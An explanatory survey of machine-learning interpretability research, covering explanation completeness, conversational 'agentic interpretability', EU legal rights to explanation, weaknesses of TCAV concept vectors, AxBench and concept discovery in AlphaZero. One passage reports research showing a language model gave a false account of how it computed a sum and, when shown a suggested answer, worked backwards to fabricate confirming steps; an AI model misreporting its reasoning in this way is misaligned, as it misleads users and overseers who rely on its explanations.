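In the experiments with flats, people who saw all eight amounts were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, although they had everything they needed to calculate them. A shorter explanation would have been easier to use but would have left out some of the causes, so designers face a difficult choice.

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's income, debts and postcode. If the bank tells her only that her income was too low, the explanation is easy to understand and true, but incomplete. She might have accepted that reason but objected to the use of her postcode, had she known about it.

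*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) describes two aims for an explanation, interpretability and completeness. An explanation is more interpretable if it is simple and uses words the user understands. It is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. A printout of every weight in a neural network would be perfectly complete, but almost no one could use it.

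Gilpin and colleagues warn against judging explanations only by how people rate them, because people prefer simple descriptions. A developer who follows such ratings may build a system that is persuasive instead of transparent. The researchers consider it unethical to use a simplified explanation to increase trust if users can't understand its limitations, and worse if someone has designed it to hide undesirable behaviour.

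One proposal is to let users ask for more detail, and to judge a method at every level of detail, from its simplest explanations to its most complete. Suppose two methods each explain a model by listing reasons. With two reasons, method A lets people predict 80% of the model's decisions and method B only 60%. With ten, A reaches 82% and B reaches 95%. A test that used only two reasons would favour A, but B would be better for an auditor with time to read all ten. An applicant might start with A's two reasons and then want B's ten.

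A curve allows a fairer comparison than a single score, but one curve can't represent every reader. Gilpin and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability depends on a user's knowledge and biases, so an auditor and an applicant would get different percentages from the same list. Developers would have to measure a curve for each kind of user or find a method that adapts to the reader.

### Explaining in conversation

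Language models may be able to adapt their explanations to the user. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should help people understand it through conversation, as a good teacher would. They call this agentic interpretability and give it three components. The model takes the initiative, for instance by offering a clarification that nobody asked for. The conversation has several turns. The model also tracks what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to choose what to explain next, while the user gradually comes to understand the model better.

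The model's information about the user can be as simple as a fact from earlier in the conversation, such as that she has never heard of a debt ratio, or it can be an explicit record of what she has understood so far. Without it, the model has to guess what she needs, and she has to keep repeating what she doesn't know. Moore and Paris asked for much the same thing in 1991, but their program could track users only within a narrow subject that its developers had described in advance.

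Kim and her co-authors accept that a conversation will probably be less complete than a direct study of the network and is harder to evaluate. The user's replies affect what the model says next, so different people receive different explanations and researchers can't easily repeat an experiment. The paper suggests testing whether people can predict the model's behaviour on new examples after the conversation, and using other language models to play the user during development. Simulated users would make development cheaper, but testing with them can't show whether a lay person would understand. The paper's examples are hypothetical, so the proposal does not yet have the kind of evidence that saliency maps have.

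The most serious problem is that a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the last digits and carrying the one. Their tracing had instead found the two parallel calculations described earlier. In another test, they gave the model a difficult calculation along with a suggested answer. It wrote out steps that seemed to confirm the suggestion. The tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find a step that would fit, but someone reading the steps would not have known this.

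Kim and colleagues agree that models don't know why they behave as they do, but they argue that the model and user can find the reasons together. They compare models to native speakers, who talk fluently but struggle to teach the rules of their grammar. The user can ask what the model would do if some detail were different, and the two can then compare its actual answers with its description of itself. For models that may be deceiving people, Kim and colleagues recommend studying the network directly, or questioning a model while researchers change its activations and check its explanations against the effects.

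This is a good answer for researchers, who can run the extra cases and look inside the model. A loan applicant usually can't do either. She may understand a conversation much better than a chart, but she has no way to tell whether the explanation is true. A patient, friendly explanation could even make her less likely to doubt it, a danger of persuasive systems that Gilpin's group described. Conversation could make explanations much more accessible, but developers would still need to check the model's statements in some other way before relying on them.

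### The legal demand for explanations

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention this requirement as one reason research on interpretable models has grown.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this phrase requires in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of how the agency had actually used the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal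 data would have changed the result.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems seriously affects them. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the article's start date. In July 2026, however, an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so people may not be able to use the right fully before then.

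Both rights concern one person's case, so a TCAV score for all refused applicants would not satisfy them. The Court's standard also requires the explanation to be simple enough for the customer and true of what the agency did, the two demands that have been hardest to meet together. Its suggestion about different data amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which many of the lay people in Jin's study liked for finding out how to improve a result. But a counterfactual can leave out causes too. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that another €300 a month would have got her the loan, without mentioning that her postcode had counted against her.

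### A study that could settle the question

None of the experiments described here followed people who were trying to contest a real decision, and most measured only some of the four outcomes. A better study would choose one real task, such as checking a refused loan or estimating the age of a fetus, and recruit people who face it. Each participant would first judge a case without the model, so that the researchers could see how the model changed their judgment.

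The researchers would then randomly assign participants to receive the prediction alone, the prediction with a short or a fuller explanation, or a conversation with the model. Another group would get a convincing explanation that had nothing to do with the model. Colin and colleagues included such a control because any explanation might make people pay more attention. The researchers would also have to plant some of the model's errors, as with the changed ages in the income data, so that they knew both the right answer and the cause of those errors.

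Afterwards, participants would rate the explanations and predict the model's answers on new cases without help. The researchers would count the errors each group had caught and compare the quality of the groups' decisions. The explanations would have to help people reject wrong predictions without rejecting more of the right ones, since a person who rejects every prediction catches every error.

Such a study would need many more people than most researchers have recruited from clinics. If the true benefit of explanations is as small as the improvement among the sonographers, about a quarter of a standard deviation, a comparison of two separate groups would need roughly 230 clinicians in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A hospital might reasonably decide that so small a benefit isn't worth pursuing, but it would also want to know whether some clinicians do much worse with explanations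 even though the average improves.

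## Do human concepts match what a model has learned?

Suppose a doctor asks whether a skin-cancer model relies on irregular streaks, which she was trained to look for. The model may contain nothing that corresponds to them. It may have a direction that responds both to the streaks and to something that often appears beside them. Or it may represent the streaks well but base its decisions on something else. TCAV would give her a number in all three cases, and she couldn't tell from the number which case applied.

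Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Kim and colleagues were optimistic because simple linear classifiers can find so many familiar concepts in a network's activations. For example, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between the concepts of human players and the representations of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Sceptics can accept this and still doubt that such concepts explain most of what a network does. Been Kim has argued for both positions. She co-wrote the AlphaZero study and later *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), a position paper that starts from the premise that people and machines have different concepts.

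### Different examples, different explanations

To test a concept, a researcher must supply labelled examples of it, known as a probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Sunnie Kim and colleagues measured how much the explanation depends on which probe dataset is used. They explained one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, with each of two public collections of photographs in which people had labelled the objects: ADE20k, with about 20,000 images, and Pascal, with about 10,000.

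Their simplest method predicted the network's answer from the list of objects in each picture. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard. With Pascal, they were a plaything and a road. Another method, NetDissect, labels single neurons by the concept they respond to most. Of the 123 neurons it labelled with both collections, 60 got very different labels. For example, one was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

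For TCAV, the researchers trained CAVs for 32 concepts on each collection and compared each concept's two CAVs using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was below 0.1 (the text gives 0.078 and a table 0.087), although each CAV was good at recognising its concept in its own collection. This makes it hard to call either vector the network's direction for "box" or "rock". It doesn't prove that the TCAV scores would differ, because in a layer with many neurons, many different boundaries can separate the same two groups of pictures.

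Ramaswamy and colleagues sensibly recommend examples that resemble the model's training data. But this undermines one of TCAV's attractions, that a user could define a concept with 30 pictures from a search engine. Few large collections have concept labels, as the researchers acknowledge, so users often have to settle for the ones that do.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation of "bedroom" in terms of "bed" suggests that a scene network recognises beds and uses them to recognise bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasoned that beds should then be easier to learn than bedrooms. They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from the features of a standard image network, then compared the results with how well the scene network recognised its own classes. They used normalised average precision, which is high when the top-ranked pictures contain the concept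 and adjusts for how common the concept is.

The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For a set of bird species, it was 2.3% for the concepts used to explain them and 65.9% for the species themselves. One method explained "bathroom" by a toilet, a shower, a countertop, a bathtub and a screen door. All five were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts, which probably explains some of the gap. All the scene network's layers were trained to recognise scenes, while each concept had only a linear classifier on features a network had learned for another purpose. However, a CAV is also a linear classifier on such features, so a concept that does badly in this test is likely to have a poor CAV too.

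### How many concepts people can use

Even a list of concepts that described a model perfectly might be too long to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 online workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each worker saw ten photographs. Some ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present, and software turned the ticks into a score for each of four scene classes. The researchers counted how often the model's answer got the highest score. Another group guessed the model's answer using ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

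| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people recognised | Model's answer identified | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

With four classes, guessing would give 25%, so all the explanations helped, but the concepts were barely better than the examples and took longer.

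The researchers conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. Their evidence for this limit is mostly workers' preferences. When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% of workers chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. Accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and the workers never tried the task with 64. But a person who needs 46 seconds to check 32 concepts will not check the hundreds that some methods use.

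### When a concept's direction includes something else

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the first responds to stripes and the second to grass. A user collects photographs to illustrate "striped", and every one shows a zebra standing on grass. These photographs all have activations of $(1, 1)$, and the random photographs, which show neither stripes nor grass, have $(0, 0)$. The boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups is a diagonal line, so the CAV for "striped" is about $(0.71,\ 0.71)$, which points towards grass as much as towards stripes.

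The user now tests whether stripes matter to the class "golf course". The network's score for this class depends only on grass, so its gradient is $(0, 1)$ for every picture. The dot product with the CAV is therefore always 0.71, and because this is positive, "striped" gets the maximum TCAV score of 1.0. As in the experiment with coloured bars, TCAV's significance test won't reveal the mistake.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call such concepts entangled. (Angus Nicolson later ran the study of sonographers.) By their definition, the CAV for concept $c_1$ is entangled with concept $c_2$ if

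$$a^{+}_{c_2} \cdot v_{c_1} > a^{-}_{c_2} \cdot v_{c_1}$$

for all activations $a^{+}_{c_2}$ of pictures with $c_2$ and $a^{-}_{c_2}$ of pictures without it. In the example, a plain lawn has activations of $(0, 1)$ and a dot product of 0.71 with the "striped" CAV, while a picture with neither has 0. The CAV therefore ranks the lawn as more striped.

In this case, the user can fix the problem by adding lawns without stripes to the comparison pictures. The widest gap is then between $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the boundary becomes vertical and the CAV becomes $(1, 0)$. The score for "golf course" no longer changes along the CAV. But the user has to suspect that grass is the problem before she can make this fix.

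Better pictures may not help if the network has merged the two concepts. Nicolson and colleagues showed how this can happen by training three networks on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. In the first network's images, every combination was equally common. In the second's, only triangles were red, and in the third's, red and triangle always occurred together. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were unrelated in the first network and slightly similar in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept.

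Even the slight similarity in the second network was enough to produce a wrong explanation. For the class "striped triangles", the TCAV scores for "striped", "triangle" and "red" were all high. Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, whatever their colour, so it probably wasn't using red. The researchers also found that the CAVs for concepts that exclude each other tend to point in opposite directions. A CAV for "red" partly means "not blue" and "not green", which few users would guess from its name.

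### Different answers from different layers

A user of TCAV also has to choose a layer, and the choice can reverse the result. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether CAVs from two layers could ever be equivalent. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activations $a_1$ of an earlier layer into those of a later one. The CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if, for every input,

$$f(a_1 + v_1) = f(a_1) + v_2$$

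A step along the concept in the earlier layer must always produce the same step along it in the later one, whatever the starting activation. Ordinary networks easily break this rule. If $f$ sets negative numbers to zero, as many layers do, a step of 0.5 raises the output for an activation of 1 from 1 to 1.5, but has no effect on the output for an activation of −1, because both −1 and −0.5 become 0. No single $v_2$ can match both outcomes. The researchers prove that the rule can hold only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly every $v_1$, which is very unlikely in a trained network.

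Inconsistent vectors often still give similar TCAV scores. But for the class "solid red squares" in the artificial images, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Inaccurate CAVs don't obviously explain this reversal, since they recognised shapes with at least 93% accuracy in every layer. In an ImageNet classifier, stripes seemed to matter for tigers and leopards near the output but not in earlier layers.

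To measure how common this is, the researchers gave each pair of a concept and a class a consistency score. If $p$ is the share of layers in which the TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs, then

$$S = |2(p - 0.5)|$$

The score is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.87 for selected pairs of ImageNet classes and concepts. The layers were evenly split for only 2.1% of the pairs, but 14% of the pairs scored 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Someone who tests a single layer therefore has a fair chance of getting the right direction, but can't tell from that test alone whether it is wrong.

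### Checks that find bad concepts

Nicolson and colleagues recommend training CAVs in several layers and checking whether the similarities between the CAVs make sense. They also suggest plotting which parts of the picture a CAV depends on, because a CAV trained on pictures with stripes on the left may represent "stripes on the left".

They tried these checks on a network that detects melanoma, using signs that dermatologists had labelled. With random pictures for comparison, the CAVs for the medical signs were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the comparison pictures were ones in which an expert had marked the sign as absent. But the CAVs for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often more similar to each other than to any others, perhaps because they shared comparison pictures. The researchers concluded that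 neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores.

This case is worrying because the scores looked fine. Many were consistent across layers, and irregular signs scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. The retinal results in the original TCAV paper were persuasive largely because they too agreed with what doctors already believed. Without knowing how accurate the CAVs are, nobody can tell whether such agreement is informative.

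These checks are cheap and worth doing, but they mostly tell the user to discard a concept, without giving her a better one.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

A concept may fail to fit because a single direction is too narrow to represent it. Stripes, for example, can vary in both width and angle, and a plane can represent both. Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD) therefore represents each concept as a subspace, which is spanned by several directions. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025), Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues tried to make MCD's concepts easier to understand.

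They cut pictures of one class into segments with the Segment Anything Model, software that its developers trained on outlines drawn by people. They then run each segment through the network in a way that ignores the rest of the picture, and group segments whose activations lie in the same subspace. Any activation vector $\phi$ in the last hidden layer splits into a part $\phi_i$ for each concept and a remainder $\phi_\perp$. If $w_k$ holds the weights for class $k$, the class score splits the same way:

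$$w_k \cdot \phi = \sum_i w_k \cdot \phi_i + w_k \cdot \phi_\perp$$

The parts always add up to the whole score, so the size of the last term shows how much the concepts don't account for, which TCAV does not show.

The researchers asked 41 online participants to match a highlighted part of a picture to one of five concepts. The participants were right 70% of the time with the new method, 43% with ACE and 31% with the original MCD. Guessing would give 20%. When the researchers masked the most important concepts first, the network's accuracy also fell faster with the new method than with the other two. One concept the new method found for a species of frog was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs they photograph.

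Cutting out segments should help with the photographs of striped things on grass, since the zebra and the lawn would usually fall in different segments. But MCD also uses subspaces and did worst in the test with people, so the improvement in understanding must have come from better segments and masking, not from the extra dimensions. The method also chooses the concepts itself, so a doctor who wants to know about irregular streaks will learn about them only if they appear among the results. The researchers tested it on only ten classes of everyday photographs, and its scores work only for a layer followed entirely by linear operations.

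### Labelled directions against discovered features

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison for language models between concepts that people define and features that a model's activations suggest. It uses 500 concepts taken from the published labels of SAE features for two Gemma 2 models. Each concept had 144 training examples. Another language model wrote the half that contained the concept, and the other half were the Gemma model's ordinary answers. The test examples included harder cases, such as a word from the concept used in a different sense.

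The first task was to detect the concept, scored by AUROC, where random guessing gets 0.5. The second was steering, or changing the activations so that the concept appears in the model's answers. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The ratings were combined with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them gives an overall score of zero.

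| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

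The detection results favour starting from human concepts. With a modest number of examples, a simple direction can detect almost any concept someone can describe, while the SAE feature with the matching label often can't. Most of this gap disappears when researchers use the labelled examples to choose the feature, so the SAE usually had a suitable feature under a different label. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels partly explain the SAEs' results.

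But the detection test was easier than it looks, because counting words, which needs no access to the model, did nearly as well as the best directions. A direction could score highly by tracking a few words typical of the concept. Because every concept came from an SAE label, the benchmark also hardly covers the case that worries sceptics most, where the model lacks a human concept.

Steering comes closer to testing what the model uses, and its results are less favourable to TCAV. The linear probe, the kind of classifier behind CAVs, was almost the best detector, yet it steered worse than the SAE features. A direction can therefore recognise a concept very well but have little of the effect on the model's output that its name suggests. The difference of averages steered better than both, and ReFT-r1 much better, so labelled examples are still useful if someone trains the direction for steering.

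Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. They labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". A feature that was active mostly on posts with a certain tag got that tag as its label. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA, a method that retrains a small part of the model and scored about 0.6 in AxBench. The features still did worse than prompting.

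This is good evidence that some SAE features match topics that people name, and that the published labels had hidden these matches. It is weaker evidence about SAEs in general, because the researchers selected the best matches from a dictionary of about 131,000 features and took LoRA's score from AxBench, where the concepts were different and often more awkward. Prompting also scored higher with the new, simpler labels, which suggests that the task had become easier. In both studies, labelled examples helped identify SAE features that match a concept, although in AxBench choosing features this way improved detection but not steering.

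### Teaching people a machine's concepts

All these tests begin or end with a concept that people can already name. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. They write $M$ for what a machine knows and $H$ for what people know, so they were searching in $M - H$. They criticize most interpretability research for covering only the overlap between $M$ and $H$.

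AlphaZero picks its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and one that it had considered and rejected. They assumed that some concept made the difference, and looked for a vector $v$ that scores the preferred line higher at every step:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

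$z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and rejected lines, respectively. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $v$, keeps most of its entries at zero. A vector of zeros would also meet these conditions as written, so in practice the method needs some margin between the two sides. Unlike a CAV, the vector requires no human-labelled examples.

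The researchers then filtered the vectors for concepts that were both new and teachable. A new concept had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and a teachable one had to have examples that helped another AI program improve faster at positions of the same kind. In one such position, most players would capture a pawn with the rook and continue the attack on the king. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This is slow and looks wrong, but it is the only way to keep the advantage.

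In the final test, four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, first solved positions on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of each concept. Afterwards, they were better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans.

This is the best evidence so far that a concept can be outside people's vocabulary without being beyond their understanding. But the study only compared four people with their own earlier results, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the concepts and how much from getting used to the puzzles. The test for novelty relied on AlphaZero's representation of human games, so it can't rule out that some grandmasters already knew the concepts. The filter also removed every concept that was hard to teach to another program, so the study doesn't show how much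 of $M - H$ people could learn.

The grandmasters learned from examples because the concepts had no good names. Schut and colleagues describe the queen's retreat as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies. A user given only that phrase would learn very little from it.

### Inventing words

Hewitt and colleagues propose to fill such gaps with neologisms, new words that a person and a model would share. Some would teach the model a precise human concept, and others would name one of the model's concepts for people. A good neologism should be general enough for many contexts but specific enough to carry precise information. They demonstrated the idea with two words, one that controls the length of a language model's answers and one that makes them more varied.

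New words could avoid the problem with SAE labels such as "during", which people take literally, because people who see an unfamiliar word have a reason to find out what it covers. The two demonstrations, however, concern length and variety, which people already understood, so they show that someone can teach a model a new word for a human idea. Teaching people a word for the model's idea is harder, and the chess study has gone further towards that, although it used no words.

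Neologisms also give users more concepts to remember. Specialists learn hundreds of technical terms, so this may be acceptable for engineers or radiologists. A loan applicant who gets one decision from a bank has no reason to learn the model's vocabulary.

### Measuring how much of a model fits human words

None of these studies measured what share of a model's behaviour human concepts can account for. Researchers could extend the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues to measure this, but people should supply the concept values, not the network. Values read from a network's activations can carry information beyond the named concept. This problem, known as leakage, would make the concepts look more complete than they are.

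For a melanoma model, dermatologists would first list the signs they consider important, without seeing the model's results. Others would mark these signs in new photographs, and the researchers would test how well the marks alone predict the model's answers, including its mistakes. Next, people would examine features found in the network and name them. A separate group, given only the names, would mark those features in the photographs. Finally, a third group would learn from examples, as the grandmasters did, to recognize the features nobody could name, and would mark those in the photographs.

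Suppose people can predict half of the model's answers by guessing. If the dermatologists' list raises this to 80%, it closes 60% of the gap between guessing and perfect prediction. The named features might raise the figure to 90%, closing 80% of the gap, and the features learned from examples might raise it to 95%, closing 90%. The remaining 10% of the gap would be what these people couldn't learn to predict with this amount of training. The researchers would also have to change the concepts one at a time and check that the model's answers change as predicted, because a list of signs that occur alongside the real causes could score just as well.

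The shares would probably differ a lot between models. A language model learns from human writing, so human words might fit more of what it has learned than they would for AlphaZero, which learned without any human writing. Kim's original approach would be enough for a model if the dermatologists' list alone allowed near-perfect prediction. But if most of the gain came from features that people had to learn from examples, a user who tested only familiar concepts would miss much of what the model does.

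## Can one explanation hold for a whole class or a whole model?

Even when a network represents stripes much as people do, it may use them differently from one photograph to the next. In a hypothetical set of 100 zebra photographs, half close-ups and half distant shots, a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score in every close-up and lowers it in every distant shot, perhaps because the network associates distant bold stripes with fences. The TCAV score is the share of photographs whose zebra score rises, so it would be 0.5.

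TCAV's significance test treats 0.5 as the score of a concept that doesn't matter. If the score stays near 0.5 in the repeated runs, the analyst will discard "striped", although it mattered in all 100 photographs. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) points out that TCAV's published software compares the concept's score with those of random CAVs instead of a fixed 0.5. That wouldn't help here if the random scores also average about 0.5.

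Three very different networks could get this score. The table gives invented effects of stripes on the zebra score.

| Network | Close-ups | Distant shots | TCAV score | Average effect | Average size, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | +0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| C | +0.001 | −0.001 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.001 |

Network A depends heavily on stripes and network C barely does, but neither the TCAV score nor the average effect distinguishes the two. The last column does, though it doesn't show where stripes help and where they hurt.

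Explaining each photograph separately avoids this problem, but then the explanations contradict each other. Stripes count for "zebra" in one photograph and against it in the next, and both explanations are correct. The user has to work out where each applies, usually from a few examples. If only five of the 100 photographs were taken from a distance, someone who looked at five at random would see no distant shots 77% of the time. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model has to generalise from examples too, because it can't read the explanations for patients it hasn't seen yet.

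### Why local explanations don't add up

For a model with one input, $x$, and score $x^2$, the straight line $2x - 1$ is an excellent explanation near $x = 1$. At $x = 1.1$, the line gives 1.2 and the true score is 1.21. But at $x = -1$, the same line gives −3, while the true score is 1. The faithful line there is $-2x - 1$, which slopes the other way. Averaging the two slopes gives 0, which wrongly suggests that $x$ has no effect.

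Ribeiro and colleagues warn that local fidelity doesn't imply global fidelity. LIME's fit doesn't constrain how well an explanation matches the model far from the input it explains. They add that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, which is true if the match is perfect. But an explanation that agrees with a model on 97% of all patients could still disagree with it on nearly everyone with a rare disease.

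One explanation can hold for a whole linear model, because each feature has the same weight for every input. In a neural network, the important features can change from input to input. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, describe a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. When they averaged the saliency maps for the whole class, the most important region was the centre of the image, which only reflects where photographers tend to put ships.

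### Choosing which explanations to show

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing the user a few local explanations that together represent the model. Their method, submodular pick, starts by explaining every text in a collection with LIME. Let $W_{ij}$ be the size of the weight that word $j$ has in the explanation of text $i$, ignoring its sign. The importance $I_j$ of a word grows with the number of texts it helps to explain, and the coverage $c(V)$ of a set of texts $V$ is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

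$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\big]\, I_j$$

The user decides how many explanations to read. The software then adds texts one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises coverage the most. This shortcut always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

Suppose the explanations for two texts contain the words "posting" and "host", a third contains only "posting", and a fourth contains only "church", all with weights of 1. The importances of "posting", "host" and "church" are then $\sqrt{3}$, $\sqrt{2}$ and 1. The software first picks one of the texts with both "posting" and "host". The other two texts with those words add no new words, so it next picks the text about the church, even though that text's explanation is the least typical.

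To test the method, the researchers asked online workers which of two classifiers would be better at telling texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One had learned from message headers and names that wouldn't help with other texts. It scored 94.0% on test data from the same source but 57.3% on new websites. The other, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% on the original test data and 69.0% on the new websites. People relying on the original test scores would therefore have chosen the wrong classifier. Workers who saw six explanations per classifier usually chose the right one, and they did much better when submodular pick had selected the texts than when the texts were selected at random.

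In another experiment, workers deleted words that they thought shouldn't matter, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. After three rounds, the classifier did much better on the new websites. The three rounds took each chain of workers about 11 minutes in total. Submodular pick again beat random selection. The workers had no training in machine learning, so this is some of the better evidence that lay people can draw useful conclusions about a whole model from local explanations.

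However, the formula ignores the sign of each weight. Once the user has seen a word count for a class, that word is covered, and a text where it counts against the class adds no further coverage of it. If the zebra explanations used "stripes" as a component, one close-up would cover it, and the user might never see a distant shot. Ribeiro and colleagues also left the method for images to future work, because a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

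### Grouping saliency maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a way to summarise images. Their maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score and passes it back through the network. If neuron $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, its relevance is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. The pixels' relevances add up to the class score.

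In spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), software makes a map for every picture in a class and shrinks the maps to the same small size. It then groups similar maps by spectral clustering, which uses the similarities between all pairs of maps. A large gap between successive eigenvalues in this calculation suggests that the groups are well separated. A person then looks at the groups and decides what each one represents.

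The researchers applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier that was very accurate on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. SpRAy produced four groups for "horse". In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other signs of riding. In the other two, one for portrait pictures and one for landscape, it relied on a source tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody using the collection had noticed.

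To check this, the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, and the classifier's "horse" score fell sharply. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained on the same collection also had excellent accuracy, but removing the tag hardly affected its output.

That network also had a fault, which inspecting saliency maps for all 20 classes had not revealed. SpRAy showed that the network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding the researchers had added to make the pictures square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers.

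These cases are convincing because the researchers went back and changed the pictures. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, which presents current tools for this analysis, argues that global methods usually can't identify individual defects in how a model decides. SpRAy can find some of them because it keeps the local maps until after the grouping.

But SpRAy groups relevance maps by where the relevance lies, not by what the image shows there. Images with the source tag ended up in two groups because the tag's position differed, and a cue whose position varies more widely might not form a group at all. For the zebra images, SpRAy would probably separate close-ups from distant shots, but someone would still have to find out how stripes affected the prediction in each group.

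### Adding up a concept's effect

Schrouff and colleagues, who include Kim, combined TCAV with integrated gradients, the attempt that Kim described as ongoing in her 2021 slides. Integrated gradients compares an input with a baseline, such as a black image, and adds up the model's sensitivity along the path between them. Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS) does this for a concept. If $a$ holds the photograph's activations and $a'$ the baseline's, then

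$$\mathrm{ICS}(x) = \big[(a - a') \cdot v_C\big] \int_0^1 \nabla h_{l,k}\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big) \cdot v_C \; d\alpha$$

The bracket measures how much more of the concept the photograph has than the baseline. The integral is the average rate at which the class score rises in the concept's direction along the path.

Suppose each unit of "striped" raises the zebra score by 0.5 until there are two units, after which the score stays at its maximum. For a photograph with four units, TCAV's derivative is 0, because adding more of the concept doesn't change the score. The average rate between a baseline with no stripes and the photograph is 0.25, so ICS is $4 \times 0.25 = 1$, the full rise in the score.

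The baseline can also be the same photograph with part of the concept removed, $a' = a - \lambda v_C$. ICS is then $h_{l,k}(a) - h_{l,k}(a')$, which is how much removing that much of the concept lowers the score.

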